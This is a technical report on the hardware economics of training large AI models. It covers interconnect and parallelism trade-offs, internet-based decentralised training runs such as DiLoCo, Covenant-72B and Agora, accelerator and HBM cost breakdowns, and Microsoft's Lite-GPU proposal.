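The developers in these records changed the model, the chips, the number of chips and the arithmetic format at the same time. DeepSeek, however, ran V3 on two versions of its network, one of which was cheaper and had fewer layers of switches. Zhao and colleagues measured nearly the same throughput on both, 272.80 billion tokens a day on one and 272.52 billion on the other. But both networks gave each GPU the same bandwidth, so the test compared ways of connecting the switches, not link speeds.

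Reports describe the layouts developers kept and seldom give timings for those they rejected. Zhao and colleagues say that tensor parallelism was inefficient on the H800 but give no measurement. Meta used software to predict the speed and memory use of many configurations, but all the settings it published use eight-way tensor parallelism.

The largest commercial models are missing from the record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep model sizes private, and outside estimates for GPT-4 range from 0.4 to 1.8 trillion total parameters, according to Xu and colleagues. GPT-4 could be a dense model that needs tensor parallelism if it is at the low end of that range, or a mixture of experts that might not need it if it is at the high end.

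Timing a few hundred training steps of DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H100s and on 2,048 H800s, with the software tuned for each, would show directly how much time the H800's slower NVLink adds to training.

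## Experiments that train over slow networks

Since 2023, several groups have trained working large models over ordinary internet connections, which suggests that fast links are not strictly necessary. The home and office connections in these experiments often carry only about a hundredth of the 25 Gb/s per GPU that Lamy-Poirier thought enough between servers.

Standard data parallelism is impractical at such speeds. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example. At a typical home upload speed of 60 Mb/s, each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and the run's 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. Developers therefore have to make the machines communicate less often, send less data each time, or both.

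### Training separately and combining rarely

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced DiLoCo in 2023. Several groups of GPUs each hold a full copy of the model and train on different data. Each group takes *H* steps alone with an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW, and only then do the groups compare how far their weights have moved:

```
change of group m = weights at last exchange − weights now
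average change    = (change 1 + ... + change M) / M
new weights       = outer optimizer(weights at last exchange, average change)
```

The outer optimizer treats the average change as a gradient. Traffic falls by a factor of *H*. Epoch AI reports that Douillard and colleagues raised *H* to 500 with a small loss of quality. In a later version, Streaming DiLoCo, the groups exchange weights in pieces while they keep training, which also lowers peak traffic.

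The slow network only connects groups of GPUs to each other. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), four groups trained independently for about 67.5 minutes between exchanges, while the GPUs inside each group shared one copy of the weights over fast links.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient per token as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI estimates from the published experiments that a run with eight groups needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run with one group to reach the same quality. Extrapolating to 10,000 groups raises that to about six times. DiLoCo reduces the demand on the network, but because it is still a form of data parallelism, there is a limit on how many groups can usefully train at once, similar to the critical batch size.

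Google is interested in the method more for coping with hardware failures than for working over slow links. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program collects weights from whichever groups respond in time, gives more influence to groups that have processed more tokens, and sends back the result while every group continues training. In the paper's simulations, each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. At that size, a single synchronised group does useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 independent groups. With 150,000 chips, the figures are 88 and 99 percent.

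Google reports model quality comparable to ordinary data parallelism. If Epoch AI's penalty applied instead, 16 groups would need about 1.7 times the compute, and only the largest simulated cluster would have a net gain (this report's calculation).

### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense model with 72 billion parameters that volunteers trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 16.9 participants, and at most 20, contributed to each round, and each was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs. Anyone could join, and a scoring system chose whose updates to use.

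Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to 2 bits, and carried what it had left out into the next round. This compressed the update 146-fold. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5 percent of the time in the computing phase. The figure was 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that trained a 10-billion-parameter model over the internet.

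The link speed limits that Lidin and colleagues give, 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, do not fit that result. A compressed update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes by this report's calculation. Links of 500 *megabytes* per second would explain the 70 seconds. If the limit really was 500 Mb/s, the GPUs could have computed for only about two thirds of the time. Even 500 megabytes per second is 800 times slower than the network connection of an eight-GPU server in Meta's Llama 3 cluster.

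The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, with 80.6 percent against 84.3 percent. Because the two models were trained on different data, the effect of the slow network cannot be isolated from this comparison.

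Every participant holds a complete copy of the model, so each participant's memory limits the model's size. At 16 bytes per parameter, Covenant-72B's weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 1,150 GB of the roughly 1,440 GB in a server with eight B200s. Lidin and colleagues had to move parts of the training state in and out of GPU memory. A dense trillion-parameter model would need about a dozen such servers per copy, connected by a fast network. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gb/s network.

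### Splitting the model across the internet

Pipeline parallelism avoids the need for full copies. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, start from what they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes work proportional to *n*³, but the result has only *n*² numbers to send. For a pipeline stage with *L* layers of width *d*, sending 32-bit numbers, this becomes

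```
FLOP per token       = 6 · 12 · L · d²
bytes sent per token = 2 · 4 · d
FLOP per byte        = 9 · L · d
```

The factor of 2 covers activations sent forward and gradients sent back. Doubling the width doubles the work per byte sent. Four layers of width 5,120 do about 184,000 FLOP per byte, and four layers of width 25,600, as in Lamy-Poirier's example, do about 920,000.

Ryabinin and colleagues measured how much of the time V100s were busy when connected at 500 Mb/s, with one layer on each GPU. The GPUs were busy 18 percent of the time with the small layers of the 2018 language model BERT, 32 percent with layers 4,096 wide, and 82 percent with layers as wide as GPT-3's (12,288). Adding 100 ms of latency cut the last figure to 60 percent. But from the paper's timings, this report calculates that the GPUs did at most about 5 TFLOP/s on the GPT-3-sized layers, a few percent of a V100's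 peak. GPUs working efficiently would finish sooner and spend a larger share of the time waiting.

The law also applies to tensor parallelism in theory, but Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that at 500 Mb/s tensor parallelism would become practical only for layers wider than 65,536. That is more than 2.5 times the width of Lamy-Poirier's trillion-parameter model and four times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

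SWARM parallelism lets several GPUs serve each pipeline stage. A sender picks any GPU in the next stage, favouring faster ones, and GPUs move to overloaded stages every few minutes. On 400 cheap T4 GPUs, it trained a model for about four weeks with a loss curve similar to that of 128 A100s using data parallelism. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused them across layers, so it needed as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion. In a speed test, the T4s reached 92 percent of the throughput they would have had with a perfect network, and 56 A100s reached 66 percent of theirs. With layers that share no weights, the figures fell to 46 percent for the T4s and 32 percent for the A100s.

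Slower chips can work with slower links because they need less data per second. *LifeTrain* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes training on a supercomputer whose compute clusters exchange data at only about 3.7 GB/s. Each cluster has a peak of 8.1 TFLOP/s, so its threshold is about 2,200 FLOP per byte, lower than the GB300's 2,780 over NVLink. The training combined pipeline and data parallelism instead of relying on tensor parallelism. When a 7-billion-parameter model was scaled from 256 to 1,024 clusters, each cluster kept 97 percent of its speed.

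### Agora

In the most demanding test so far, the company Pluralis Research trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026 (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Pluralis split the model's 32 layers into seven stages, and each GPU held one. The company ran the first and last stages on its own GPUs and supplied four GPUs for each of the five middle stages. Volunteers filled the remaining places, at most about 60 at a time and 330 over the whole run. More than half of the volunteers' GPUs were gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and 5090. Programs called trainers, which ran without GPUs, passed each sequence from stage to stage.

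At 200 Mb/s, the minimum download speed for volunteers, an L40S GPU with a peak of 362 TFLOP/s needs about 14.5 million FLOP per byte to stay busy, but a middle stage does only 184,000 (new calculations). The model's width alone was therefore not enough, so Avraham and colleagues forced every layer to write its output into the same small subspace. A GPU sends only about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, and the receiver rebuilds the rest exactly. This hundred-fold reduction raises the stage to about 18 million FLOP per byte, slightly more than the GPU needs.

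They also dropped the usual exchange of gradients between GPUs that hold the same stage. Each GPU updates its own copy, and every 20 steps the copies average 5 percent of their weights in the background, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The copies drift apart in between, so the GPU that ran a sequence forward also has to run it backward. In a test on a smaller model, using a different GPU for the backward pass left the loss clearly worse after 8,000 steps.

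The run sustained about 170,000 tokens per second while volunteers joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same peak FLOP/s, it processed 63 percent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B. The first and last stages, on Pluralis's data-centre connections, reached 39 and 36 percent utilization, while the middle stages reached 19 to 22 percent. Part of that gap arose because Avraham and colleagues deliberately kept spare GPUs in the middle stages to cover for volunteers who left.

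Bandwidth above the 200 Mb/s required for admission made no difference to how much work a volunteer's GPU did, though this finding depends on the hundred-fold compression and on the exclusion of slower connections. Latency did matter, with the lowest-latency GPUs processing 98 batches a minute and the highest-latency ones (up to 80 ms) processing 58. The type of GPU also mattered, and L40S cards did more work than the nominally faster RTX PRO 6000. The effects of latency and GPU type are hard to separate because half of the low-latency GPUs were L40S cards and none of the highest-latency ones were.

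Training loss stayed slightly above that of a reference run on a conventional cluster. The reference run used the same compression and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the harm from unreliable volunteers and not from those methods. The reference run also covered less than half as many steps.

### Would larger models be easier?

Avraham and colleagues use the square-cube reasoning to argue that slow links will matter less as models grow. Developers usually add layers as they increase width, and if the extra layers fit in the same stages, the work per byte grows with the square of the width. A fixed network delay also takes up a smaller share of a longer computation. Compression may improve too, since their 1-billion-parameter model needed 40 numbers per token at a width of 2,048 and the larger one needed only 51 at 5,120. They do not claim that these two cases establish a general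 rule.

Memory is the weak point in this argument. Without tensor parallelism, one GPU has to hold at least one whole layer. One layer of Lamy-Poirier's 1.26-trillion-parameter model has 7.9 billion parameters, and its 16-bit weights and gradients take 31 GB, more than an RTX 4090's memory. Agora keeps the optimizer state in the host computer, where this layer's optimizer state and 32-bit weights would take another 94 GB. If developers add pipeline stages instead of putting more layers in each stage, each sequence crosses the internet more times.

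The argument also concerns how busy the GPUs are, and a training run can keep its GPUs busy while having far too few of them. A larger model needs more arithmetic, so finishing in the same time takes more GPUs and therefore more copies of each stage. Avraham and colleagues chose not to add GPUs to their slowest stage because more copies would have drifted further apart and slowed learning.

### Size and speed next to frontier runs

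The table compares three training runs over the internet with Llama 3.1 405B. The FLOP total for Agora was measured, and the others are calculated at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | GPUs at one time | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | about 105 | 3.1 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 112 | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 160 or more at full strength | 4.8 × 10²³ |
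| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Training Covenant-72B took about one eightieth of the arithmetic used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and would have taken around 80 days at the run's average participation. At that pace, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 18 years, and at Agora's pace about 135 years (new calculations). Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It doesn't expect bandwidth to prevent much larger runs, but doubts that volunteers will contribute enough compute to train a frontier model this decade.

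Adding participants would shorten these times, but the more there are, the more tokens the model needs to reach the same quality. Finishing Llama's training arithmetic in two months would take over a hundred times as many groups as Covenant-72B had. By Epoch AI's rule, the model would then need about 2.5 times as many tokens, so finishing in two months would take still more groups.

The difficulty of finding enough electricity in one place gives large companies a different reason to train across distant sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Lockwood (2026) notes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* that Microsoft intends to train across several regions. Those plans rely on large clusters with fast links inside each site.

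Lamy-Poirier's claim was about the shortest possible training time, and these runs mostly don't contradict it. They refute the stronger claim that a large model can't be trained without fast links, and Agora comes closest to doing without them. None of the runs splits a multiplication across the internet, and none comes near the speed of a frontier run. Developers seem to value that speed. Lockwood looked at a couple of dozen production runs and found that developers preferred training to take hours or days rather than weeks or months, partly because problems with a model then show up sooner.

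The runs weaken the claim that cheap training needs fast links. Agora used about 1.6 times as much peak computing capacity per token as the H100 cluster, not counting any loss of quality. It would still be cheaper if its GPUs, with their ordinary internet connections, cost less than 63 percent as much per unit of peak speed as GPUs in a cluster.

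## Cost accounts: what chips, memory and networks cost

Whether faster links or larger memories save money depends on their price. Developers rarely publish their bills, so most of the evidence comes from outside analysts who combine prices, reported orders and estimates of what each part costs to make.

### How the cost of a training run divides

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. A developer still owns its hardware after a run ends, so they charged each run only for the value that the hardware lost in the meantime:

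```
hardware cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32
```

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the factor 0.32 accounts for how quickly chips lose value as newer ones appear. On this basis, hardware and energy for GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, although the machines cost about $800 million to buy. Totals based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average.

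Accelerator chips made up 44 percent of the average cost of hardware and energy, the rest of the server 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also included the cost of staff and of all the experiments before the final run. Staff then made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The network's share fell to between 9 and 13 percent.

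The network figures are weak evidence because Cottier and colleagues assumed that the network made up 19 percent of the purchase price for every model, a share they took from a reference design for H100 clusters. NVLink is counted in the server's share, which rests on just three comparisons between the price of an eight-GPU server and that of eight separate GPUs. The averages therefore cannot show whether developers with faster links paid more for them.

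Epoch AI has since estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB200 racks costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. Its inputs give a yearly electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7 percent of the total (calculated for this report). The data centre would cost about $13 billion a year if servers and network equipment lasted three years, and about $7 billion if they lasted seven.

SemiAnalysis's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives a purchase price of $3.1 million for a GB200 rack, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. If the extra $0.8 million all went to the network, as Epoch AI assumes, the network would account for 17 or 18 percent of the data centre's yearly cost (a new calculation). This is an upper limit, since some of the money buys storage. The share is close to the 2024 average, although the racks contain a much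 larger NVLink domain.

Energy is a larger share of the cost in an estimate from the server maker Foxconn. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation about six times as high, so power is about 14 percent of the two combined. The bill works out to nearly 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load, while Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents.

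### What goes into the price of one accelerator

A B200 sells for $30,000 to $40,000 but costs much less to make. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown, to which the last column adds each part's share of a $35,000 selling price (a new calculation):

| Part | Cost | Share of production cost | Share of selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
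| HBM, 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Logic dies (the processor itself) | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Other parts | $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Gross margin | | | 82% |

Packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM stacks into one unit. If it fails, Nvidia loses both the dies and the memory. Epoch AI estimates these losses at $420 to $1,700 per good chip.

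Epoch AI used a range of plausible values for each uncertain input, such as $14 to $17 per GB for HBM, and simulated the total many times. The result leaves out research, software and networking, which Nvidia pays for out of its margin. Nvidia also sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, where its margin is probably lower than 82 percent.

### The memory shortage of 2026

HBM's share of component cost was already rising before the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025 across chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The later figure could be from 54 to 73 percent with all the cost uncertainties at their extremes. Spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

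Epoch AI's series stops there, but prices have kept rising. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that a 36 GB stack of HBM4, the newest generation, may go from $600 to $1,300 in 2027, or from about $17 to $36 per GB. Industry sources quoted in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) also expect prices to more than double.

At $36 per GB, the HBM in a B200 would cost about $6,900 instead of $2,900 and make up about two thirds of the production cost (calculated for this report). The extra $4,000 is about 11 percent of the selling price. Nvidia could absorb this and still keep a gross margin of about 70 percent, but it seems to be passing on at least some of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* links the planned price rise to memory costs. Microsoft attributes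 about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital spending for fiscal 2026 to higher component prices, according to *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026).

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports that memory makes up 62 percent of the estimated $38,902 cost of an Nvidia Vera Rubin module with two GPUs and one CPU. That share includes both HBM and 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a slower type of memory attached to the CPU. At $600 per stack, the HBM would cost about $9,600, or a quarter of the module's cost (this report's calculation), and the LPDDR5X would account for most of the memory cost.

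Morgan Stanley estimates the price of a GB300 rack at about $4 million and that of a Vera Rubin rack at $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Memory outside the GPU packages makes up about $2 million of the Vera Rubin rack's price and accounts for 43 percent of the increase, more than the GPUs do.

### What a fast rack adds to price and power

The NVLink parts account for little of a rack's price. *VR200 BOM拆解與ODM格局* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Morgan Stanley's estimates, lists the NVLink switch chips in a GB300 rack at $64,800, which is $900 per GPU and 1.6 percent of the rack's price. In a Vera Rubin rack they cost $144,000, or 1.8 percent. Other network chips make up 6.5 percent of the price of the GB300 rack and 7.4 percent of the price of the Vera Rubin rack.

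The switch chips connect to the GPUs through 5,184 copper cables. *GB200 Hardware Architecture* (Patel, Chu and Tseng, 2024) calls some investors' estimate of $3,000 per GPU for this wiring far too high. Even at that price, the cables and switch chips together would make up only about 7 percent of the cost of a GB300 rack.

Copper cables are cheap but reach only about a metre at these speeds, so Nvidia has to pack all 72 GPUs close together. A GB200 rack draws about 124 kW and needs liquid cooling, while a typical rack of air-cooled H100 servers draws about 40 kW. Morgan Stanley estimates that the GB200 rack's cooling parts cost about as much as its NVLink switch chips.

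The copper links use little of that power. *The Hot Chip is a Rack*, a 2025 tutorial from the Hot Chips industry conference, gives about 5 picojoules per bit for passive copper and 23 for cables with active electronics. If every GPU sent and received at full NVLink speed, copper would use about 5 kW per rack, or 4 percent of the total. This is a new calculation and leaves out the power used for switching.

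Optical links reach further but cost far more. Patel and colleagues calculate that optical transceivers for the same 72 GPUs would cost Nvidia $550,800 per rack, or about $2.2 million to the customer at Nvidia's usual margin of 75 percent. The transceivers would also draw almost 20 kW. That electricity would cost only about $12,000 a year at Epoch AI's prices, but a site with a fixed power supply could run about 14 percent fewer racks.

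### When dearer links pay for themselves

The cost identity gives the utilization at which a dearer cluster does a fixed run for the same money:

```
break-even utilization = old utilization × (new price / old price)
```

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* gives July 2026 prices for a large cloud company that owns its machines. A B200 in an eight-GPU server costs $1.73 an hour, and a GB200 in a 72-GPU rack costs $1.86. Both are Blackwell chips, so the difference in cost approximates the price of a larger NVLink domain, although the racks also have different CPUs and cooling.

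Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On B200s, which have a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, a run of that size at 40 percent utilization would take 11.7 million GPU-hours and cost $20.3 million. The table shows the same run with other NVLink options. All the results were calculated for this report. The last three rows add the estimated 2024 price of the optical parts to the GB200's hourly price, using Epoch AI's rule that a dollar of equipment costs 24 cents a year.

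| Links | Price per GPU-hour | Cost at 40% utilization | Utilization needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs per domain | $1.73 | $20.3 million | 40% |
| 72 GPUs, copper | $1.86 | $21.8 million | 43% |
| 72 GPUs, optical | $2.72 | $31.9 million | 63% |
| 576 GPUs, sold at Nvidia's cost | $2.13 | $24.9 million | 49% |
| 576 GPUs, sold at a 75% margin | $2.92 | $34.3 million | 68% |

The copper rack pays for itself if it raises utilization by three percentage points. At 50 percent utilization, it would cut the cost by 14 percent, to $17.4 million. Mixture-of-experts models could plausibly gain that much, since a 72-GPU domain keeps much of their expert traffic off the slower network. The gain is less certain for a dense model like Llama 3.1 405B, because its tensor parallelism already fits in eight GPUs.

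The table slightly underrates the rack because it assumes that both chips have the same peak speed. The GB200's peak speed is about 11 percent higher, at 2,500 TFLOP/s. With that figure, the rack is cheaper at any utilization above 39 percent, so it could save money without improving utilization.

Breakdowns could cancel this advantage. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the rack's copper NVLink connections were still unreliable after long testing, and that operators had poor tools for finding faults. If such faults stopped the rack 7 percent of the time, it would need 46 percent utilization while running, instead of 43 percent.

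Better software and newer chips can both bring larger gains than better links, and software does so without new hardware. In the benchmarks that Patel and Nishball describe, utilization for a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024. They estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, but it has about 2.5 times the peak speed. An H100 cluster at 54 percent utilization therefore costs about the same per FLOP as a GB200 cluster at 34 percent (calculated here from these figures).

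Optical links are much harder to justify. Patel and colleagues call the 576-GPU version basically untenable even if Nvidia made no profit on the links. That seems too strong for training alone, since at zero margin this version would break even with the copper rack if it raised utilization from 43 to 49 percent. At Nvidia's usual margin, the required gain in utilization is implausibly large.

### When halving the memory pays for itself

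The same method works for HBM. Halving a Blackwell GPU's 192 GB removes 96 GB, but how much the customer saves depends on the price of HBM and on whether Nvidia adds its margin to it. The table gives the saving as a share of the GB200's hourly cost, and the lowest utilization at which the smaller memory still saves money. These are new calculations that start from 40 percent utilization.

| HBM price | Nvidia sells HBM at cost | Nvidia adds a 75% margin |
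|---|---|---|
| $15 per GB | 2% (39% utilization) | 8% (37% utilization) |
| $36 per GB | 5% (38% utilization) | 16% (33% utilization) |

Halving the memory saves little at the older price. At the price expected for 2027, it could cut the cost of a run by up to a sixth, provided the run loses less than a sixth of its speed. A dense model spread across many GPUs might lose almost none, since it needed only about 40 GB per B200 in simulations by Subramanian and colleagues.

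Some mixture-of-experts runs would lose far more. In Nvidia's test, smaller microbatches caused a 36 percent slowdown, more than twice the largest saving in the table.

Prices suggest that customers pay much more for extra memory than the memory itself costs. The GB300 has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200, about 100 GB more HBM and a larger power budget. By Morgan Stanley's estimates, its rack costs about $9,200 more per GPU, around six times the cost of 100 GB of HBM at $15 per GB. SemiAnalysis prices the GB300 at $2.31 an hour, 24 percent above the GB200, so it needs to train 24 percent faster to break even. Nvidia's MLPerf comparison showed gains of up to 60 percent.

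### Why chip makers keep adding memory

Makers sell the same accelerators for training and for serving, which means running a finished model for users. Serving needs far more memory relative to arithmetic. The GPUs must hold all the weights and a cache of intermediate results for every open conversation, which grows with the conversation's length. To produce each new token, a GPU reads the active weights and that cache from HBM, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. With more capacity, the GPUs can serve more conversations at once and use each read of the weights for all of them.

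The weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.6 TB, more than the 1,536 GB on eight GPUs with 192 GB each. A rack of 72 of these GPUs has 13.8 TB, which leaves about 12.2 TB for caches of conversation data. Halving the HBM would leave 5.3 TB for caches, or 57 percent less (new calculations).

Large domains help serving too, sometimes more than they help training. In a SemiAnalysis comparison, serving GLM 5/5.1, a large Chinese open model, at 86 tokens per second per user cost $0.27 per million tokens on B200s and $0.08 on GB200 racks. But the advantage depends heavily on the settings. In a similar test with 8-bit numbers at 88 tokens per second, serving cost about half as much on B200s as on GB300 racks. A cloud company that expects to use its machines for both training and serving may still buy more memory and faster links than a training run alone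 would justify.

Training can also use extra memory for larger microbatches, long sequences and stored activations, but the shortage is testing how much customers value capacity. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to consider less HBM for Rubin Ultra, a GPU planned for 2027. Nvidia's first priority is the speed of the memory's connections, followed by the number of GPUs it can ship. TrendForce expects any reduction to come from stacking fewer layers in each unit. A month later, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move from 12 layers to eight.

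Using fewer layers cuts capacity by a third without narrowing the connection to the GPU. Nvidia would be giving up capacity to protect bandwidth and the number of chips, which Lamy-Poirier's analysis implies matter more for training. But scarce supply is forcing the choice, and customers may face higher costs elsewhere. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, expects that cloud providers may have to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

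### Does interconnect dominate the cost?

Interconnect makes up a minority of the cost of training. A generous estimate for GB300 racks puts it at about 28 percent of the hardware price, compared with about 53 percent for GPUs (new calculations). That estimate includes the switch chips, the other network chips, the investors' inflated figure for the cables and all $0.8 million of equipment outside the rack. Nvidia's gross margin on the GPUs alone is probably around 40 percent of the hardware price, more than all the links together. Interconnect's share of a model's full development cost is smaller still, because that cost also includes staff and energy.

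The network's indirect effect on training cost, through GPU utilization, can be much larger than the cost of the network equipment. In the 2021 Selene tests on 1,536 GPUs, ZeRO-3 used more than three times as many GPU-days as 3D parallelism, and no saving on network equipment could make up for a loss that large. Good software can also make up for much of the difference in link speed, as it did in DeepSeek's training run on H800s.

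A developer deciding how much to spend on the network should therefore compare the savings from a cheaper one with the utilization it might lose. By the data centre estimate above, halving the cost of the network between racks would save at most about 9 percent of the total. That saving disappears if utilization falls from 40 percent to below about 36.5 percent.

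## Hardware comparisons: many small devices or fewer large ones

A developer who pays for fast links must also choose what size of chip to connect. In 2021, chip makers were building ever larger GPUs with as much memory as possible. Lamy-Poirier attributed this partly to smaller models, which can avoid a lot of complicated software by running on one big device. A trillion-parameter model needs that software anyway, so large devices mainly have drawbacks for it, because they cost more and are short of memory bandwidth.

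The bandwidth problem arises because a processor die, the piece of silicon that holds the cores, connects to memory and other chips mostly along its edge. Doubling the width of a square die quadruples the area for cores but only doubles the length of its edge.

Memory bandwidth has fallen behind arithmetic speed. An A100 can do about 306 FLOP in the time it takes to load one 16-bit number from HBM. Nvidia lists its newest GPU, Rubin, with a training speed of 17,500 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and an HBM bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s. Rubin can do about 911 FLOP while loading one 8-bit number (calculated for this report), so each number has to be used in about three times as much arithmetic as on an A100 to keep the chip busy.

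A smaller chip doesn't necessarily have more memory bandwidth relative to its speed. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes Google's TPU 8t, a training chip with a peak of 12,600 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and 6.5 TB/s of HBM bandwidth, both about a third of Rubin's figures. At peak rates, the TPU can do about 1,930 FLOP in the time it takes to load one byte from HBM, compared with about 1,820 for Rubin, so the TPU has slightly less bandwidth for its speed.

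### Microsoft's Lite-GPU proposal

Canakci, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Good things come in small packages*, worked out the case for small devices in more detail at Microsoft Research. A Lite-GPU has a single small processor die. In their main example, four Lite-GPUs replace one H100, each with a quarter of its die area, arithmetic speed and memory. The total silicon stays the same, but the total edge doubles:

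```
one die of side s:        area s²              edge 4s
four dies of side s/2:    area 4 × s²/4 = s²   edge 4 × 2s = 8s
```

The designer can use the extra edge for HBM, for links or for both. This is the benefit that Lamy-Poirier had in mind.

Small dies are also cheaper to make. A flaw in the silicon can ruin the die it falls on, and a small die takes less good silicon with it. Canakci and colleagues calculate that the yield, the share of dies that work, is 1.8 times as high for the quarter-size die, which cuts manufacturing cost by almost half. A standard formula for randomly scattered flaws shows what this implies:

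```
yield = e^(−die area × flaws per unit area)
```

A ratio of 1.8 corresponds to a yield of about 46 percent for the large die and 82 percent for the small one (calculated for this report). The small die's real advantage is probably smaller, since chip makers make many flawed dies usable by switching off the faulty cores.

The saving also applies to only a small part of the price. In Epoch AI's breakdown of the B200, the logic dies account for $900 of the chip's $6,400 cost. Cutting the $900 by 44 percent saves about $400, or 1 percent of a $35,000 selling price. Even if small GPUs also eliminated all the costs of advanced packaging and failed packages, the saving would be about $2,500, or 7 percent of the selling price (new calculations). They could not eliminate all of the packaging cost, because a Lite-GPU still needs a package that joins its die to its HBM.

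Canakci and colleagues also expect small GPUs to be easier to cool. Large GPUs already slow down to avoid overheating, but air could cool small ones, which might then run at higher clock speeds. Operators could also save power by slowing some of the small GPUs while others run at full speed, whereas the cores in a large GPU all slow down together.

The main obstacle is communication, because data that used to move within one H100 now has to cross a network between four chips. Canakci and colleagues rely on co-packaged optics, which convert electrical signals to light within millimetres of the processor. They expect these optics to raise the bandwidth leaving a chip's package by a factor of 10 to 100 over the next decade and to carry signals tens of metres. The Hot Chips tutorial of August 2025 lists their energy use as 5 to 10 picojoules per bit, close to copper's, but says they are not yet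 deployed at scale.

### The modelled results cover serving

To test the idea, Canakci and colleagues calculated how fast Lite-GPUs could serve a trained model. They assumed prompts of 1,500 tokens and required the first token within one second and each later token within 50 milliseconds. Each group could have up to eight H100s or 32 Lite-GPUs. They modelled reading the prompt, which arithmetic speed usually limits, separately from generating the answer, which memory bandwidth usually limits.

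The next table gives the throughput per computing core from Canakci and colleagues' slides, with the H100 set to 1. The customised design for reading prompts has twice the link bandwidth of the plain version and a 10 percent faster clock. The one for generating answers has extra memory and link bandwidth.

| Phase | Lite-GPU | GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
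| Reading the prompt | Plain quarter of an H100 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Reading the prompt | Customised | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Generating the answer | Plain quarter of an H100 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Generating the answer | Customised | 1.64 | 1.08 |

Dividing an H100 into four without adding bandwidth made it 9 to 17 percent less efficient. The large gain for GPT-3 came during generation from extra memory bandwidth, which matters much less in training.

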